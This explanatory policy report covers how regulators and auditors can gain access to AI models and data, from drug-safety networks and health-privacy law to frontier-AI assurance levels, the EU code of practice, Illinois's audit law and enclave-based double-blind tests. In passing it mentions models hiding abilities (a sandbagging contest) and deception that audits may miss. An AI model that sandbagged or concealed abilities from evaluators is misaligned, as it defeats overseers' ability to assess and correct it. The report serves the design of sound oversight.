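1. The FDA decides what it wants to know, for example whether a vaccine causes a particular bowel problem.
2. A coordinating centre led by the Harvard Pilgrim Health Care Institute prepares a program to answer the question.
3. Each data holder runs the program on its own computers. The same program works everywhere because all the data holders have converted their records to one format.
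4. The data holders review the output and return it, mostly as counts.

The vaccine question comes from a real study. Researchers used the pilot system to study about 1.3 million doses of RotaTeq, a rotavirus vaccine, and estimated that the first dose caused about 1.5 extra cases of bowel obstruction per 100,000 infants. They had experts confirm cases from the medical records rather than relying on the diagnosis codes alone. A cleared inspector could check tumour labels in a similar way.

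The European Medicines Agency (EMA) started a network called DARWIN EU in 2022. Erasmus University Medical Center in Rotterdam coordinates it. By early 2025, it had about 30 data partners in 16 countries, with records of roughly 180 million patients from hospitals, family doctors, registries and other sources. The EMA and national regulators ask the questions, the medical center writes a protocol and a program, and the partners run the program locally. The EMA publishes the study protocols and reports in a public catalogue, so unwelcome results are hard to hide.

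Several features of these networks would suit AI audits. Data holders join once and then answer many questions, so the parties don't negotiate a new contract for every study. The regulator chooses the question and pays for the work, and the product's manufacturer takes no part.

Other features of Sentinel don't carry over to AI audits. Any data holder can read the programs that Sentinel sends out, but a manufacturer may want to hide its model from the hospitals. The insurance claims that Sentinel uses contain no scans, and no network has a standing supply of tumour outlines drawn by experts. A drug maker can't block a query, because the records already show who took the drug. But to test a model that hospitals don't yet use, the regulator needs a copy from its owner.

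This last difference disappears once hospitals are using the model. If they keep its predictions alongside the later diagnoses, a regulator can query those records without having the model. Such queries would be the closest AI equivalent of Sentinel, and they would address the FDA's concern about devices whose performance declines after sale. Hospitals would have to store each prediction with the version of the model that made it.

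### What health-data law allows

What HIPAA requires depends on who runs the test and why. A hospital can test a model on its own records without patients' permission when deciding whether to buy it, because HIPAA treats this as quality assessment, which is part of running a hospital. If the main purpose is to produce general knowledge, the test is research, and the hospital normally needs each patient's permission, a waiver from a review board, or records stripped of identifying details.

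HIPAA also allows hospitals to disclose records to a public health authority that has legal power to collect them. The FDA relies on this rule for Sentinel, so it doesn't need patients' permission or a review board's approval for each query. A private auditor doesn't count as a public health authority unless it works on behalf of one. The rule doesn't require disclosure, so a hospital can refuse even the FDA.

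An enclave doesn't remove the need for a contract. According to guidance from the US health department, a cloud company that stores encrypted patient records is subject to HIPAA even if it has no key to decrypt them. A hospital that sends scans to an enclave in Google's cloud therefore needs the same kind of agreement with Google as it would for any other cloud service.

The GDPR covers any use of personal data, including running a model on scans that never leave the hospital. Federated evaluation reduces what the hospital discloses, but the test still needs a legal basis. For health data, the hospital also needs a special ground, such as scientific research or a public interest in the safety of medical devices. These grounds depend partly on national law, so lawyers in two EU countries may give their hospitals different answers about the same test.

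An auditor may be legally responsible for data it can't see. In a 2018 case about notes that Jehovah's Witnesses took while preaching door to door, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that an organisation that helps decide why and how others use personal data can share responsibility for them, even if it has no access to them. A benchmark committee that defines which patients to include and what to compute could well fit that description, so it should sign an agreement with the hospitals that divides their duties under the GDPR.

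### The European Health Data Space

The European Health Data Space Regulation, a newer EU law, will give some auditors a right to use health data. It came into force in March 2025, but its rules on using records for purposes other than treatment mostly apply from March 2029. For some kinds of data, such as genomic data, they apply from March 2031.

An applicant will ask a national health data access body for a permit instead of negotiating with each hospital. If the body grants it, the hospitals have to supply the data. The permitted purposes include research, policymaking and regulation, and the law specifically permits testing and evaluating algorithms, including those in AI systems and medical devices. It bans uses such as advertising and setting a person's insurance terms.

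The applicant works on the records in a "secure processing environment", a controlled computer system that restricts access and logs what users do. The applicant can take out only anonymous results. The law doesn't require encrypted memory or attestation, so the system is not necessarily a secure enclave.

Under this arrangement, the auditor in the tumour case could look at scans inside the environment, with the patients' identities removed, and check the labels itself. The hospitals would not run the test, so they could not withhold a score. Permit holders must also publish their results within 18 months of finishing. However, the manufacturer would have to put its model on a computer run by somebody else. If it refused, the access body could add an enclave to the environment.

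Patients will have a right to opt out. If many do, and they differ from those who stay in, the test may not represent the hospital's patients as a whole.

### The dispute over assurance laboratories

The United States has no equivalent right of access, and most of its hospitals lack the staff to test AI systems themselves. In late 2023, leaders of the Coalition for Health AI proposed a national network of assurance laboratories that would test models for hospitals. Officials from the FDA and the federal office for health information technology joined in the proposal. The coalition's members include large hospital systems such as the Mayo Clinic and technology companies such as Microsoft and Google.

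Critics, including Republican members of Congress in 2024, objected that the companies and hospitals behind the coalition also develop AI. They could end up writing the standards for their smaller competitors or testing those competitors' products. In October 2025, Jim O'Neill, then deputy secretary of the health department, publicly distanced the department from the coalition.

By then, the coalition had moved from dedicated laboratories towards a list of companies that offer testing services. One of them, BeeKeeperAI, runs models on hospital data inside secure enclaves. The enclave makes a conflict of interest less dangerous, because a laboratory can't copy a competitor's weights if it can't see them. But a biased laboratory could still choose an unfair test, so hospitals would still need to know who sets the standards and who owns the laboratory.

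### Four levels of assurance for frontier AI

For frontier models, the most advanced general-purpose models, the dispute is mainly about how much the company must show. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) so that readers know how much confidence an audit justifies. They describe their cost estimates as very uncertain.

| Level | Typical length | Main access | What the audit can still miss | Estimated cost |
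|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months | API access to several versions of a model, with the option to switch off safety filters, and a few internal documents | Hidden abilities, undisclosed systems and any deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| AAL-2 | Months | Some of the model's internal workings, samples of logs and training data, staff interviews | Problems in areas the auditor did not sample, and long-running concealment | $1 million or more |
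| AAL-3 | Several years | Full access to all models, training data and relevant decisions | Very sophisticated deception and compromised hardware | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4 | Continuous | Tamper-evident records of all computing, and inspections at short notice | Evasion methods that nobody has thought of | Several million dollars a year |

They recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for all frontier companies and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading ones. They thought AAL-2 would be feasible by mid-2026, and that AAL-3 might be feasible by early 2027 and AAL-4 by late 2027 if heavy investment began soon.

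The levels describe audits of whole companies. Brundage and colleagues warn that a correct finding about one system can mislead people about the company that owns it. An auditor might test the best-behaved model while the company uses a riskier one internally. The company might change a filter or give the model a new tool after the test. A well-protected public service might run on model weights that are easy to steal.

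An enclave can support an audit at any level of this scheme, because the level depends on what the auditor can examine. AVERI's test of Gemini hid the questions better than ordinary API access does, but it only involved sending prompts to one model, which is less access than AAL-1 describes. Hardware attestation is one of the methods listed for AAL-4, where it would help show that there was no hidden training or undeclared system.

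### Who pays the auditor

Brundage and colleagues want lead auditors to have no direct financial stake in the company they audit. Payment should not depend on the result, people who move between AI companies and auditors should wait before working on an audit, and everyone should disclose their ties. They also advise auditors not to sell consulting to the companies they audit.

These rules leave a gap, because an auditor that depends on a company for its next contract has a reason to be lenient. In other industries, a client that provides more than 10% or 15% of an auditor's income counts as a threat to its independence. An auditor with clients of equal size would need at least seven to stay below 15%, and there may not be seven frontier companies willing to hire it. Brundage and colleagues suggest that the limit may have to be higher in AI, but they want the industry to make progress on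 other ways of paying auditors by the end of 2026. At AAL-3, someone other than the company would have to pay the auditor.

Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes that AI companies pay into a shared fund, starting with money from members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. Auditors would then not be paid directly by the companies they audit. But if the companies also controlled the fund, auditors would have reason not to offend the industry, so an outside body should choose who gets the money.

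*Frontier AI Auditing* has many authors who work for organisations that test AI models and could gain from more demand for audits. This is a reason to look for other estimates of the cost and benefit of audits, but the paper's proposed independence rules would also restrict these organisations.

### The EU code of practice

The EU's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) offers companies a voluntary way to show that they meet the AI Act's rules for general-purpose AI. Its safety and security chapter applies to models that could cause large-scale harm. A company that signs it must have qualified independent evaluators test such a model, unless the model is similar to, or safer than, one already assessed as acceptable. The company can also skip outside testing if it searched early enough and found no qualified evaluator, for example after a public call lasting 20 business days.

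Under the code, an independent evaluator can't depend on the company financially, operationally or through its management. This seems to exclude an auditor that gets most of its income from the company, although the code sets no percentage.

The company must give evaluators adequate access, which may include the model's activations, its raw outputs and the version of the model with the fewest safeguards. It must also supply relevant training data, test sets and earlier results "as appropriate". The code gives 20 business days as a suitable period for most evaluations.

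Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, point out that the code doesn't specify what "appropriate" access means in practice. They propose three levels:

- With black-box access, the evaluator sends prompts, reads the replies and gets little other information. This might suit a minor update.
- With grey-box access, the evaluator also sees some of the internal calculations and can train the model further. This might suit a large jump in ability.
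- White-box access adds full use of the activations and other internal signals, along with detailed information about the data and safeguards. It might suit a model whose release depends on the test.

Practice has fallen well short of the code's standard. Charnock and colleagues report that outside evaluators had a week or less to test Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. In that time, an evaluator can run existing tests but has little time to design new ones or repeat those that fail.

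The code bars a company from storing or analysing the inputs and outputs of an outside evaluation without the evaluator's express permission, a rule that directly affects secret tests. An enclave would let the evaluator verify that the company complies instead of having to trust it.

The code does mention attested hardware enclaves, but as a measure to protect unreleased weights while they are in use, "as appropriate". A company that already runs its models this way has done part of the engineering for a double-blind test. The code doesn't state whether an attested score counts as evidence, although nothing in the evaluation rules excludes it.

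The AI Act is binding even on providers that don't sign the voluntary code. The European Commission's power to demand information and access to models was due to take effect on 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). Under the Act, the Commission can evaluate a general-purpose model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and it can ask for access through an API or other technical means, including source code.

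### Illinois requires an annual audit

In July 2026, Illinois adopted SB 315, the first US state law to require independent audits of frontier developers. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* explains that large developers must hire an auditor every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after they first qualify as large, whichever is later. California and New York have similar safety laws, but Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that neither requires an independent audit.

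The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires audits of companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models with more than 10<sup>26</sup> calculations. Each company must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, such as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people. The auditor checks whether the company has met the law's requirements for the framework, including the requirement to follow it.

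This is an audit of procedures, and the law doesn't require the auditor to test a model. An auditor could find that a company had followed every step in its framework without learning whether the model would help someone build a weapon. The auditor could ask to repeat some of the company's tests, but only if this was "reasonably necessary" to check compliance.

The auditor has a right to all materials that meet that standard, including unredacted versions of the documents the company publishes. The company may require the auditor to read them on its premises and may restrict copying and note-taking. The audit clause doesn't mention weights, training data or enclaves, but it requires auditors to follow generally accepted standards and best practices, so attested tests could become part of the audit if the profession adopts them.

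The independence rules are stricter than current practice in some respects, though the company still chooses and pays its auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, payment can't depend on the result, and the lead auditor must sign the report.

The law also limits what outsiders learn. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state. DLA Piper (2026) points out that no state body has an explicit right to the full version. But the law exempts any unredacted copies the state holds from freedom-of-information requests, so legislators seem to have expected officials to obtain some full reports.

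If the auditor tested a model in an enclave, the report could include a signed attestation like those in the Attestable Audits design. The company would have little reason to redact the attestation, and officials could later use it to check which model the company was running.

The maximum fine is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. A first fine for skipping the audit could therefore be about the same as the estimated cost of an AAL-2 audit, so the fine is a weak deterrent for a company with revenue of more than $500 million. The damage to the company's reputation may matter more.

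The audit duty may not remain a state matter. Companies can comply with equivalent federal rules instead, if the state designates any. According to DLA Piper, independent audits are also under consideration in a bipartisan draft federal law, the Great American AI Act.

### Which rules open the model or the data?

No single rule gives an auditor everything the regulator with the tumour model would want.

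| Rule | Access to the model's weights | Access to data | Treatment of enclaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| HIPAA | None | Allows hospitals to disclose records in some cases, but doesn't compel them | Encrypted records in the cloud still need a contract |
| European Health Data Space, mostly from 2029 | None | Health records, for permit holders | Not required |
| EU AI Act, medical devices | For certification bodies, as a last resort | The developer's training and test data | Not mentioned |
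| *Code of Practice for GPAI* | Activations and raw outputs where appropriate, but no right to a copy of the weights | Relevant training data and test sets where appropriate | Protection for weights, not evidence |
| Illinois SB 315 | Not mentioned in the audit clause | Materials reasonably necessary for the audit | Not mentioned |

The AI Act's rules for medical devices are the most useful for the tumour case. Once they apply, the body that certifies the device will have access to the manufacturer's datasets. If every other reasonable way of checking the device has failed, the certifying body can also ask for the trained model and its parameters. It will have no right to the records of hospitals that the manufacturer has never worked with, which would show how the model performs elsewhere. A European regulator could combine these rules with a permit under the European Health Data Space,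 but a US regulator would still depend on hospitals that volunteer.

None of these rules treats an attested score as proof. Until a regulator or standards body says what it will accept, an auditor should explain in its report what the attestation covers and whom the reader has to trust.

### Could privacy technology make audits narrower?

Some critics of current testing would worry that, if enclaves succeed, companies could use them to avoid broader audits. An enclave is easiest to use when the auditor has a fixed list of questions and wants a small result. A company could offer such a test, publish the signed score, and then refuse to let anyone interview its staff, examine its training data or train a copy of the model to reveal hidden abilities. The cryptographic signature would make this narrow audit look thorough.

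There is a strong case for giving auditors access to more than a model's replies. *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box* (2025) compares testing a model only through its replies to doing biology without a microscope. Such tests have found real risks, but they do not reliably reveal some of a model's tendencies. In the sandbagging contest, for example, further training exposed abilities that the transcripts had not revealed. Brundage and colleagues add that a narrow audit scope can let an organisation keep its commitments in form but not in substance.

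The companies also control what they offer, as they did in OpenMined's early trials.

Beers and Toner nevertheless see the technology as a way to get more access. Companies have long cited privacy, security and intellectual property when refusing access to outside researchers. If an enclave or a remote query can protect all three, those concerns are no longer "conclusive excuses". Governments could then require companies to answer important questions they would rather avoid. Beers and Toner cite as an example a proposed US law that would make social media companies share data with researchers whose projects a federal agency had approved. The EU already has a comparable rule for very large online platforms. Beers and Toner also want legal protection for auditors, so that a company can't suspend their accounts or sue them for their work.

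The technology can also make audits deeper. Charnock and colleagues suggest that companies might be more willing to grant white-box access if privacy tools can support it. For now, the alternative to a test in an enclave is often a test through an API, where the company can read the questions, so even a narrow double-blind test is an improvement.

Enclaves remove one reason for refusing access, but a company can still refuse for other reasons unless someone else decides how far the audit goes. The Illinois law will be an early test, because from 2028 the auditor can argue that it needs a particular kind of access to do its legal duty. A company that offers only an enclave and a list of approved functions will then have to explain why that is enough.

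Until then, auditors can protect themselves with a contract that lets them widen the test if they find something unexpected, and publish what they asked for but did not get. The audit report should state its assurance level beside the score, so that readers don't mistake a well-protected test of one model for an audit of the company.
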